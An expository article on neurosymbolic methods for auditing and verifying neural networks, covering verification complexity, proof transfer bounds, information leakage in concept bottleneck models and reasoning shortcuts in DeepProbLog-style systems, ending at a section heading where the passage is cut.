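# Neurosymbolic methods for auditing and verifying learned systems

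## What a symbolic description must provide for an audit or a proof

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic systems, which work with explicit statements such as rules, logical formulas, programs and graphs of facts. Researchers have pursued the combination since at least the 1990s, mostly hoping to build systems that need less data or reason more reliably. It is also useful for oversight, because once people can connect a trained network to symbols, they can read the symbols, compare them with a rule, or pass them to a theorem prover. How much these checks establish about the network depends on the connection, which is usually imperfect.

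Definitions of the field vary. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, defines it by two kinds of algorithm, one that turns a symbolic system into a network and one that turns a trained network into a symbolic description. A survey, *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reserves the term for networks joined to components such as solvers or logical rules, and objects that authors often apply it to methods with no such component. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted the architectures into six types, but according to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) no taxonomy is generally accepted. For oversight, the translation from network to symbols matters most, because a network's internal workings are hard to read directly.

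### Hidden states and why they are hard to read

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by constants called weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, and a learned system is any system whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from such weights. The lists of numbers passed between layers are the network's hidden state. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and has one list per token at every layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 768 entries, so a ten-token sentence produces 7,680 numbers per layer.

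These numbers have no labels. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) explains that single neurons fire for unrelated inputs, so a neuron does not stand for one thing. Researchers usually address this by training a second network that rebuilds the hidden state from a much longer list, in which only a few entries are active at a time. They label each entry, or feature, by summarising the texts that activate it. The part of the hidden state that the features fail to rebuild, called the residual, remains unlabelled.

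Ladner and Althoff tested whether such a reading survives rewording by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. In GPT-2, with one common kind of feature network, replacing a single word with a synonym preserved roughly 11 of the 20, averaged over layers, and rewording the whole sentence preserved about 5. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 18 and 14. In one example, the features first indicated someone cultivating a pathogen, then workplace culture after a synonym swap. Some of this instability comes from the model rather than the labels, since GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. An auditor who sees only the labels cannot tell whether the instability comes from the model or the labels.

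### Why proving things about the network directly is hard

One could skip the reading and instead prove that the network meets a specification, a formal statement of what it must or must not do, for every input in a given range. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the standard example of local robustness, which requires an image classifier to keep its answer when every pixel of a given picture changes by up to some small amount. The proof has to cover all the pictures that such changes can produce, whereas a test checks only one.

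ReLU neurons make a network hard to verify. Each one is either on (it passes its sum along) or off (it outputs zero). If every neuron's state is fixed, the network reduces to a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But a network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and for 300 neurons that is about 10⁹⁰. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether some allowed input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete, repairing an earlier proof by Guy Katz and colleagues. The result holds even for networks with one layer and one output, and every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Some variants are harder. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), the problem is PSPACE-hard for certain specifications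 of networks that run on low-precision numbers, and no algorithm can settle every case for some networks that process graphs.

Verifiers can often avoid the worst case by approximating. They pass a range of values through the layers instead of a single value. Suppose two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds those two together. The result is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2. A crude verifier that treats the sum and the difference as unrelated gets −4 to 4. A range that is too wide can stop the verifier from certifying a true property, but it never leads the verifier to certify a false one. When the verifier fails to certify a property, it splits the problem into cases and tries again, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

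Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report what current tools can verify in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182 with a counterexample. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The upper figure somewhat overstates what the tools can handle, because it comes from a single image classifier with 18 problems, some of which let only one pixel change. Two image classifiers built as transformers, the architecture that language models use, are a better guide to how verification would work on language models. They have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and their designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. An open language model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times larger.

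The number of possible text inputs grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every possible input.

The nearest thing to a proof about a real language model covers only very small changes to the input. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They certified, for example, that one attention head (a component that weights the other tokens when it updates one of them) keeps giving most weight to the same token when the numbers encoding a sentence shift slightly. At their larger settings, the permitted shift was 3–7% of the distance to the nearest sentence that differs by one token, so the certified region contains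 no other sentence. For results across several layers, they estimated an error term from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor, which makes those results weaker than a proof.

### Where the symbols come in

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* that verifying large language models directly is intractable without significant abstraction. Symbols provide this abstraction, and engineers can introduce them at different times.

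Researchers can build symbols into a network during training. A concept bottleneck, for instance, forces the network to pass its decision through a layer of named concepts, while other methods penalise the network whenever it breaks a logical rule. If the network is already trained, researchers can extract a symbolic description from it in the form of a decision tree, a program, a graph or a list of labelled features. They can also leave the network's interior alone and check its outputs symbolically, as a shield does when it blocks actions that break a formal rule.

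The choice between a training penalty, an output check and extraction affects what can be guaranteed about a system. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A training penalty only encourages compliance, because the network can still break a rule to improve its score elsewhere, and nothing forces it to follow the rule on future inputs. An output check can enforce compliance, because it can reject or repair a bad result every time the system runs. Extraction does neither, since it leaves the network unchanged, and its value depends entirely on how good the translation is.

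*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer classification with four scales. Reasoning runs from implicit pattern-matching to formal inference, and Interfacing from raw lists of numbers to formal languages with fixed meanings. Learning covers how a system combines data with knowledge that people supply. Assurances starts with networks trained under no requirements, moves through constraints during training, layers that rule out forbidden outputs and checks after training, and ends with networks whose architecture makes a violation impossible. A system can be high on one scale and low on another. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, uses a network to propose steps and the proof language Lean to check them. The finished proofs are certain, but the system cannot explain why it proposed a particular lemma. The Assurances scale is incomplete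 for oversight because it ranks how an assurance enters a system but not what the assurance covers. AlphaProof's assurance covers the proof but does not make the network easier to understand.

### Audits, guarantees and three tests of a description

Guo and colleagues reviewed 150 publications and grouped the methods by whether they support verification, traceability (a record of the steps behind a decision) or correction. They argue, fairly, that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 confirm that a company has a risk process but don't check whether the system's decisions are right. They recommend designing systems for auditing from the start. That advice is more useful to a hospital choosing a new system than to an overseer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) that its developer has already trained.

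The term "auditing" is sometimes used to include formal proof, but the two should be distinguished. An audit looks for problems, and finding none does not prove that none exist. A formal proof establishes a guarantee, which holds for every input in a stated range under stated assumptions. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) illustrates the difference with guardrail classifiers, the smaller models that screen prompts for harmful content. Classifiers that performed well in tests still contained regions where they provably failed, which the tests had not revealed. The method does not produce prompts that fall in those regions, so the practical danger remains unknown.

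Guarantees depend on assumptions that can be wrong. Marra and colleagues stress that a system can provably meet its specification and still fail to do what people wanted, if the specification did not capture their intent. The verifier can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that others can check.

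A symbolic description, for its part, can be right in one respect and wrong in another. Fidelity is the share of tested inputs on which the description gives the same output as the network; d'Avila Garcez treats it as the standard measure for extracted knowledge. Faithfulness is the degree to which the description reflects the computation that produced the output. Take a network that approves loans, and an extracted rule that approves anyone with an income above 40,000. The rule might match the network on 99% of applicants while the network in fact relies on postcodes, which happen to track income in the test data. Fidelity is high and faithfulness is low. To find out, an investigator has to intervene: change the income, hold the postcode fixed, and see whether the decision moves. (Usage is not uniform. Ladner and Althoff call a replacement faithful when its numerical output stays close to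 the original's, which is nearer to fidelity.)

Grounding is the match between what a symbol means to people and what the corresponding network state responds to. Marra and colleagues describe a network that is given images of three handwritten digits and trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by classifying every image as zero. This is a reasoning shortcut, and an auditor could not detect it from a log of the system's reasoning, because 0 + 0 = 0 is correct arithmetic.

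Which of these properties matter depends on the task. Carrying a proof over from a program to a network requires fidelity, investigating why a model made a decision requires faithfulness, and using any rule that mentions things such as pedestrians or pathogens requires grounding.

### What a guarantee is about

Every guarantee is about a particular object, and people easily mistake one object for another. Sometimes the object is the network itself, as in the verification competition. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides this kind of guarantee for language models of 4 to 70 billion parameters by restricting the input to a single prompt. Its method grows a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and applies a fixed test to each finished reply. The true probability of an acceptable reply lies between the total probability of the replies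 that have passed and one minus the total probability of those that have failed. These bounds are sound whenever the user stops, but they apply only to that prompt and that test.

The object being verified can also be a symbolic replacement for part of a model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in GPT-2 with a symbolic program, adjusts the model around it and verifies the resulting circuit over 1,280 prompts. As the paper notes, this does not verify unmodified GPT-2. In other cases the object is a single output, such as a proof. When Lean accepts a proof, that proof is correct, but the next one needs its own check. Finally, the object can be a formal model of the world. A shield that provably keeps a robot from colliding is proven to work only within a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings, so the real robot's safety depends on the accuracy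 of that description and of the robot's sensors.

### How much of a proof carries over

When we replace a network with a symbolic program and prove something about the program, we still want assurance about the network, so we need to measure how much the two differ. A short argument then shows how much of the proven guarantee carries over to the network.

Let f be the network and g the program. Let S(x, y) mean that output y is acceptable for input x, and suppose someone has proved S(x, g(x)) for every input x. Now take any input on which the network violates the specification. The program's output there is acceptable and the network's is not, so the two outputs differ. Every violation is therefore also a disagreement. If inputs come from a distribution D, and the network and the program disagree with probability at most e under D, then

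Pr[f violates S] ≤ Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)] ≤ e.

The bound is only an upper limit. Many disagreements may be harmless, so the true violation rate could be far below e, or zero. The argument holds only if each input has one output, so for a language model that samples its replies, the random draw has to count as part of the input. The specification must also apply to each input separately. If a controller makes 1,000 decisions in a row, the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run can be as high as 1,000 times e. When e is 0.1%, that limit is 100%, so the bound gives no information.

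People usually estimate e by testing. Suppose they draw 3,000 inputs independently from D and find no disagreement. The probability of this result is (1 − e)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 0.001. So with 95% confidence, the disagreement rate is at most about 0.1%, and the violation rate has the same bound. Over a billion queries, that bound still allows up to a million violations. Lowering it to one expected violation per billion queries would take about three billion tests with no disagreement.

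All of this holds only for D. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the ceiling rises to k times e. Without a limit on k, there is no ceiling. A kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 test inputs has a 74% chance of never appearing among 3,000 draws, yet it may be common among a different group of users. The same limit applies when Wadhwa and colleagues extend their per-prompt bounds to a population of prompts. They report with 95% confidence that at least 42% of a set of adversarial contexts were risky for every model and task they tried, but that figure applies only to the distribution they sampled from. An attacker does not sample from any agreed distribution and needs only one disagreeing input that is also a violation, which they can search for.

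The alternative to sampling is to prove that the network and its replacement agree across a whole range of inputs. Ladner and Althoff attempted a version of this for GPT-2, bounding how much a feature network can differ from the layer it replaces when words are swapped for synonyms. They had to treat each layer separately because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. Retraining the feature network to make it easier to verify cut the proven error bound at one layer by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed among the top features under every permitted change.

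## Concept bottleneck image classifiers and information leakage

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from an image, such as "the wing is red", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. If the design works as described, an overseer can read the reasons for a decision from the concepts predicted in the middle of the network, without having to search for symbols after training.

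The idea is older than modern deep learning. Early systems for recognising faces and animals used it, until networks that predicted labels directly from pixels became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea and showed that it could come close to those networks' accuracy.

### The original model

In a concept bottleneck classifier, a concept predictor g turns an image x into a list of scores, one per concept, and a label predictor f turns the scores into a label, so the output is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues built g from ordinary image networks by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept. Training requires images that people have annotated with both the concepts and the label, and it aims to reduce two measures of error, called losses. The concept loss compares the scores with the annotated concepts, and the task loss compares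 the predicted label with the correct one.

Three training schemes combine the task and concept losses differently. Independent training fits g and f separately and trains f on the annotated concepts, so f receives g's imperfect predictions only when the system is in use. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on the scores that g produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, so a small λ gives more weight to predicting the label than to predicting the concepts.

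Koh and colleagues tried all three on two datasets. One has 36,369 knee X-rays, and the task is to grade arthritis severity from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Training | Knee grade, typical error | Bird species, accuracy | Bird concepts, error |
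|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% | 3.1% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 82.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the knee task, but increased it by 2 to 7 percentage points on the bird task. To test whether the standard network had learned the concepts anyway, a linear probe was fitted to its hidden state after training. The probe's error in predicting concepts was almost three times as high as the bottleneck model's, which favours building concepts in over looking for them later.

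For oversight, the main attraction is that a person can correct the model while it is running. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the annotated values and recomputing the label. On the knee X-ray task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did best once all ten were correct, since its label predictor had learned from annotated values. But correcting the concepts of one joint model, trained with a very small λ of 0.01, made its grades slightly worse.

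Corrections also helped on the birds, but that result overstates how well the method works. The individual annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every crow, for instance, the same 112 concept values. Someone who supplies all of those values has in effect named the species. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained a label predictor on the bird concepts alone, which reached 100% accuracy. Koh and colleagues also call their bird results optimistic.

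### How a concept score leaks

Replacing a model's concept scores for an X-ray with the correct values can, surprisingly, make its grade less accurate. This happens because a concept is either present or absent, but its score can take any value between 0 and 1 and so can carry other information, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose half the birds in a dataset belong to species A and half to species B. All of them have red wings, but only A has a hooked beak, and "red wing" is the only concept on the list. Because the concept is true of every bird, a predictor that uses only its true-or-false value cannot exceed 50% accuracy. Now suppose the network gives "red wing" a score of 0.9 when the beak is hooked and 0.6 when it is not. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as "present" and concept accuracy is 100%. The label predictor can then classify every bird correctly by answering A whenever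 the score exceeds 0.75. An overseer sees "red wing" marked present for every bird and cannot tell from this that the classification depends on the beak.

Correcting the score now makes the classifier less accurate. If a person looks at a bird of species B, agrees that its wing is red and sets the score to 1, the classifier changes its answer to A. Doing this for every bird lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%.

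Joint training rewards this arrangement. With the usual logarithmic loss, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 raise the concept loss by 0.31 on average compared with a perfect score of 1, while predicting the species with certainty instead of guessing lowers the species loss by 0.69. At λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for the birds, the increase in concept loss shrinks to 0.003. The reduction in species loss is then more than 200 times as large.

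### Evidence that real models leak

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by restricting the knee model to one concept at a time. Predicting the grade from that concept's true value gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained bottlenecks with the same single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten, so the single score must have carried information beyond the concept. Models trained sequentially or independently had errors close to those from the true concept values, which suggested that keeping the grade out of concept training might prevent leakage.

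Training a concept bottleneck sequentially does not prevent information leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained one this way to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A score for "is a 4" reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, and that distance helps to separate the remaining digits.

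They then replaced the concepts with meaningless ones, made by cutting the space of images at random. The scores for 100 such concepts predicted odd or even with 92% accuracy, and their yes/no values did so with 78%. The 78% isn't leakage in the strict sense, because the information is in the concept values, but it means that high accuracy through a bottleneck is weak evidence that the concepts are the relevant ones.

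The most thorough check of the bird models is *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), which uses the original annotations, where each photograph was described by a single crowd worker. Classifiers given these true per-image concepts identified the species only 37.5% of the time, whereas published bottlenecks exceed 70%. The annotations contain mistakes, so 37.5% is a rough reference and not an upper limit on accuracy.

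Stronger evidence comes from comparing the per-species labels with the per-image annotations. They agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, partly because a bird's legs or tail may be out of view. A model that predicted what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% against the per-species labels, but the bottlenecks scored 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy so far above 82% is possible only if the model uses cues to the species to predict its typical attributes, including hidden ones. The model would then be inferring concepts from species, the reverse of the intended design.

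Researchers limited each concept score to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels to find where the extra information entered. The species accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, which means that much of the information had come from elsewhere in the picture. Even the restricted model often used the wrong patch. With per-species labels, the strongest response fell near the right body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the head identifies the species and so predicts all its attributes. Per-image labels gave a better balance, with 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, but the figure for tail concepts was still only 8%. This failure of grounding can occur even when the label predictor uses only the concept scores.

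### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure of leakage is surplus accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. This is 50 points in the red-wing example, but the measure does not show which concept leaks.

Parisini and colleagues measure each concept separately. Let c be the true concept, ĉ the model's score for it and y the label. Their concepts-task leakage score is

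CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label and I is mutual information, the amount by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the true concept carries 0 bits about the species, the score carries 1 bit and the uncertainty is 1 bit, so CTL is 1, its maximum. A companion score measures how much the scores for two concepts reveal about each other beyond what the true concepts do.

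These scores detect problems that accuracy does not reveal. On one synthetic dataset, Parisini and colleagues compared two models whose concept and task accuracies were all about 99%. After full correction, one matched a predictor trained on the true concepts and the other fell 30 points short. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

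A low CTL score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.002 for an energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and labels fit together. The energy-based model's CTL is near zero only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. CTL also examines one concept at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of concept scores reveals.

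### Remedies and what they cost

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor can reduce leakage. It removes the leak in the red-wing example, and Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in hard models, which combine rounding with independent training. Rounding works less well when the concepts themselves identify the label. Saralajew and colleagues found that rounding a standard bird model's scores barely changed how accurately they predicted the species (69.0% before and 68.5% after), because the 112 rounded values still identify it. With per-image labels, rounding lowered accuracy by five points.

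Limiting leakage reduces accuracy much more when the list of concepts is short. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tested bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model, which leaks very little, reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with a side channel (extra unlabelled neurons that also feed the label predictor) reached 73.3%.

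Espinosa Zarlenga argues from such results that some leakage is benign. The side channel should hold whatever the concepts lack, and each concept's own information should stay in its own score. To encourage this, he adds a loss that measures the task error after every concept has its true value. The resulting model had 500 unlabelled neurons, yet it relied on nearly the same concepts as the model without them: for each species, 4.3 of their five largest weights matched on average, against 4.5 for two training runs of the low-leakage model. Since a short list can never explain a decision fully, he sees no reason to prefer the less accurate model. For someone who mainly wants correct labels, this is convincing. It should worry an overseer more, because a gain of 26 points came through neurons that have no names. (Developers of language models face the same trade-off: Madsen, Ismail and colleagues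 (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, also combine named concepts with an unnamed remainder.)

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later showed a limit to this argument. Their paper, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions while correcting its concepts does arbitrarily large harm. A correction changes a concept score but not the side channel, and the label predictor may never have seen the two values together in training.

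People also rarely correct every concept. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, the fully corrected models did slightly better than the uncorrected ones, but in 91.2% of the orders the average loss rose above its starting value at some point. Adding a penalty on harmful steps reduced this to 51.4% and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The harm was usually small, and the worst rise in average loss was about 0.005 without the new penalty and 0.0004 with it. Still, a radiologist who corrects two concepts out of fifty can't be sure that this improved the diagnosis.

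Concept embedding models give each concept a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score. From the image, the network computes two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and derives a score from them. It mixes the vectors in proportion to the score and passes the mixture on. A person corrects the concept by setting the score to 1 or 0, which selects one vector. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), describes this design as keeping the clear attribution of a bottleneck.

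In tests by Saralajew and colleagues, an embedding model identified 76.9% of birds, compared with 72.6% for a standard bottleneck, but its visible scores alone could account for only 69.7%. With per-image labels, the gap was 15 points. Blurring the body part that a concept names lowered that concept's score by 0.034 on average, little more than blurring a random area did, yet it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Parisini and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged.

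Embedding models often improve when people correct their concept predictions, which would normally suggest that they use their concepts. Parisini and colleagues found another possible reason. Both vectors for a concept come from the image, so the network can put more information about the label into the one that matches the concept's true value. Correcting the concept then selects that vector. They found this effect on the bird dataset and one synthetic dataset, but not on three others.

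### Label-free bottlenecks

Annotating concepts is expensive, so many developers now skip it. Instead, a language model proposes concepts that might matter for the task, and a vision-language model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, scores how well each image fits each concept. Developers then train a label predictor on the scores. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these bottleneck models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

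Label-free models also weaken grounding, because no person has checked whether the concept is in the picture. "Curved beak" means whatever raises CLIP's similarity score for that phrase, and Marra and colleagues warn that a label-free model may inherit CLIP's mistakes about meaning along with its knowledge. Saralajew and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting the image region that a concept describes left 87–90% of the concept's score intact.

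*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a more direct test, which scrambles the CLIP similarities so that the concept names no longer fit the images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then drop to chance accuracy, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes. The label-free model leaked strongly, because its label predictor could still predict the class from the exact concept scores. Without annotations, developers cannot compute Parisini's leakage scores either. Parisini and colleagues suggest testing such designs on annotated datasets.

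### What a correct-looking concept layer establishes

In a bottleneck without a side channel or embeddings, two images with identical scores always get identical labels. If the scores are rounded to yes or no, ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, and a program can check the label predictor on each one to prove, for instance, that it never grades a knee as severe when every concept is absent. With 112 concepts there are too many combinations to list, but the label predictor is often a single linear layer, which is easy to analyse. These proofs cover only the label predictor. Whether "bone spur: absent" is true of the X-ray depends on the concept predictor, a much larger network about which nothing has been proved. If the scores are not rounded, the proof must also cover values such as 0.6, which have no agreed meaning.

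High concept accuracy is evidence only that the scores usually agree with the annotations on images like those in the test. To find out whether the concepts drive the decision, an overseer has to intervene by correcting a few of them or blurring the part of the image they describe. According to Parisini and colleagues, a standard bottleneck that gets worse when its concepts are corrected has certainly leaked, but one that improves may have leaked as well.

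A concept bottleneck model can predict most concepts correctly and still get the label wrong. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The bottleneck models misidentified about 48% of the birds, compared with 63% for a standard network. They got only about 7% of the concepts wrong, but with 112 concepts that is roughly eight errors per bird.

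## A driving model that obeys its rules with the wrong concepts

The concept bottlenecks described above learn their concepts from annotated images. In a related family of models, developers usually annotate only the final decisions and write the rules that connect concepts to decisions. They rely on these rules to give the concepts their meaning. The model's decisions then follow the rules, but the concepts it learns may not match their names.

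### How a logic layer uses a network's symbols

The best-known system of this kind is DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. A network takes an image and assigns each symbol a probability, say 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". A logic layer then derives the decision from hand-written rules. If the rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, the car may go only when both are absent. DeepProbLog treats the symbols as independent given the image, so the probability of going is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the probability of stopping is 0.92.

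In general, the probability of a decision is the total probability of all the concept combinations that lead to it:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over every c with β(c) = y.

Here x is the input, y is the decision, c is a combination of concept values, and β(c) is the decision the rules give for c. Training adjusts the network to make the correct decisions more probable, while the rules stay fixed.

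An auditor can trace the logic step exactly. The 0.92 is the sum of 0.72 for a red light alone, 0.02 for a pedestrian alone and 0.18 for both. But as Marra and colleagues note, such a trace is faithful only to the symbolic computation and does not explain how the network produced 0.9 and 0.2.

Semantic loss uses the rules during training. The network predicts both the concepts and the decision, and the loss penalises it for concepts that would not lead to the correct decision. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), points out that the rules play no part when the model runs. There is therefore no logic step to trace and, as with any training penalty, nothing enforces the rules. Logic tensor networks, another common design, replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

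### Pedestrians labelled as red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows what can go wrong because the stopping rule treats red lights and pedestrians alike. Suppose the network outputs "red light" whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian. The car still stops exactly when it should, so nothing in training corrects the network, even if the data include every possible scene. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the trace gives a red light as the reason.

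Now suppose a developer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The network labels a pedestrian as a red light, the logic layer correctly applies the new rule for red lights, and the ambulance does not stop.

Marconato and colleagues also measured concept quality on real dashcam images, whereas the ambulance is only an illustration. The model chose among four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) using 21 yes/no concepts and a set of safety rules. They scored actions and concepts by F1, which runs from 0 to 100. Missed and false detections both lower the score.

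| What DeepProbLog was trained on | Actions, F1 | Concepts, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with a term that spreads out concept predictions | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The system scored 39.4 on concepts without concept labels and 60.5 with them, so the difficulty of recognising the concepts does not fully explain the lower score. For some actions, the model without labels predicted the same combination of concepts in every scene. The model with labels scored about three points lower on actions, so a developer choosing by action score would pick the model with worse concepts. Still, an action score of 71.4 is far from perfect, and some of the concept errors are probably ordinary mistakes.

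### The smallest example, and how to count shortcuts

The same problem appears with only two symbols. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let the label be 1 if a differs from b and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network inverts both symbols:

| True a, b | Correct label | Network's a, b | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

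Every symbol is wrong and every label is right. The table covers all possible inputs, so no additional labelled example could reveal the error.

To state this formally, let g be the true combination of concepts and α(g) the combination that the network outputs for it. The network has learned a reasoning shortcut if α(g) ≠ g for at least one g, and yet

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

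The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings α that satisfy the equation, minus one for the correct mapping. This count assumes that each image determines its true concepts and that the concepts determine the label.

Two binary symbols have four combinations, so there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to map combinations to combinations. A mapping gets every label right if it sends each combination to one of the two that share its label. There are 2⁴ = 16 such mappings, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network has to process each symbol separately with the same function, only four functions are possible: keep the value, invert it, always output 0, or always output 1. The last two give wrong labels, so inversion is the only shortcut.

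The stopping rule allows more shortcuts, because only one combination of "red light" and "pedestrian" means go and the other three all mean stop. A network can map those three to one another in any way and still make perfect decisions. This gives 3³ = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. In 15 of the 27, at least one scene with a pedestrian is classified as "red light, no pedestrian", which would send the ambulance forward. These counts do not give the probability of a shortcut, because training may favour some mappings over others.

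If a model learns its rules as well as its concepts, as a concept bottleneck model does, even more combinations of wrong concepts and wrong rules can produce correct labels. Marconato and colleagues report in their overview that most remedies for ordinary shortcuts do not carry over to this case.

### Digit sums

In the example from Marra and colleagues, a network can satisfy an addition rule by reading every digit image as 0, but only because it isn't given any sums. In the standard version of the task, each pair of images is labelled with its sum, and a label of 9 rules out reading both images as 0.

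Known sums can be enough to determine every digit. Two images of the same digit d have the sum 2d, so a network that reads each image separately, and reads all images of a digit alike, must read both as d. If the training data contains every pair, this rules out all shortcuts. But a network that reads both images together can still swap the digits or choose any other pair with the right sum. Marconato and colleagues tested three methods on data that contained every pair, training 30 models with near-perfect label predictions for each. Shortcuts affected 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of those with semantic loss and all of the logic tensor networks. When the models had to read each digit separately, shortcuts affected none of them.

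Reading each digit separately does not ensure that a model learns the digits correctly when some pairs are missing from the training data. In another test, that data had only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight of two even digits and eight of two odd digits. Models trained with semantic loss scored 99.3 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits, so a developer who checked only the sums would have seen almost no errors.

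### Checking the rules before training

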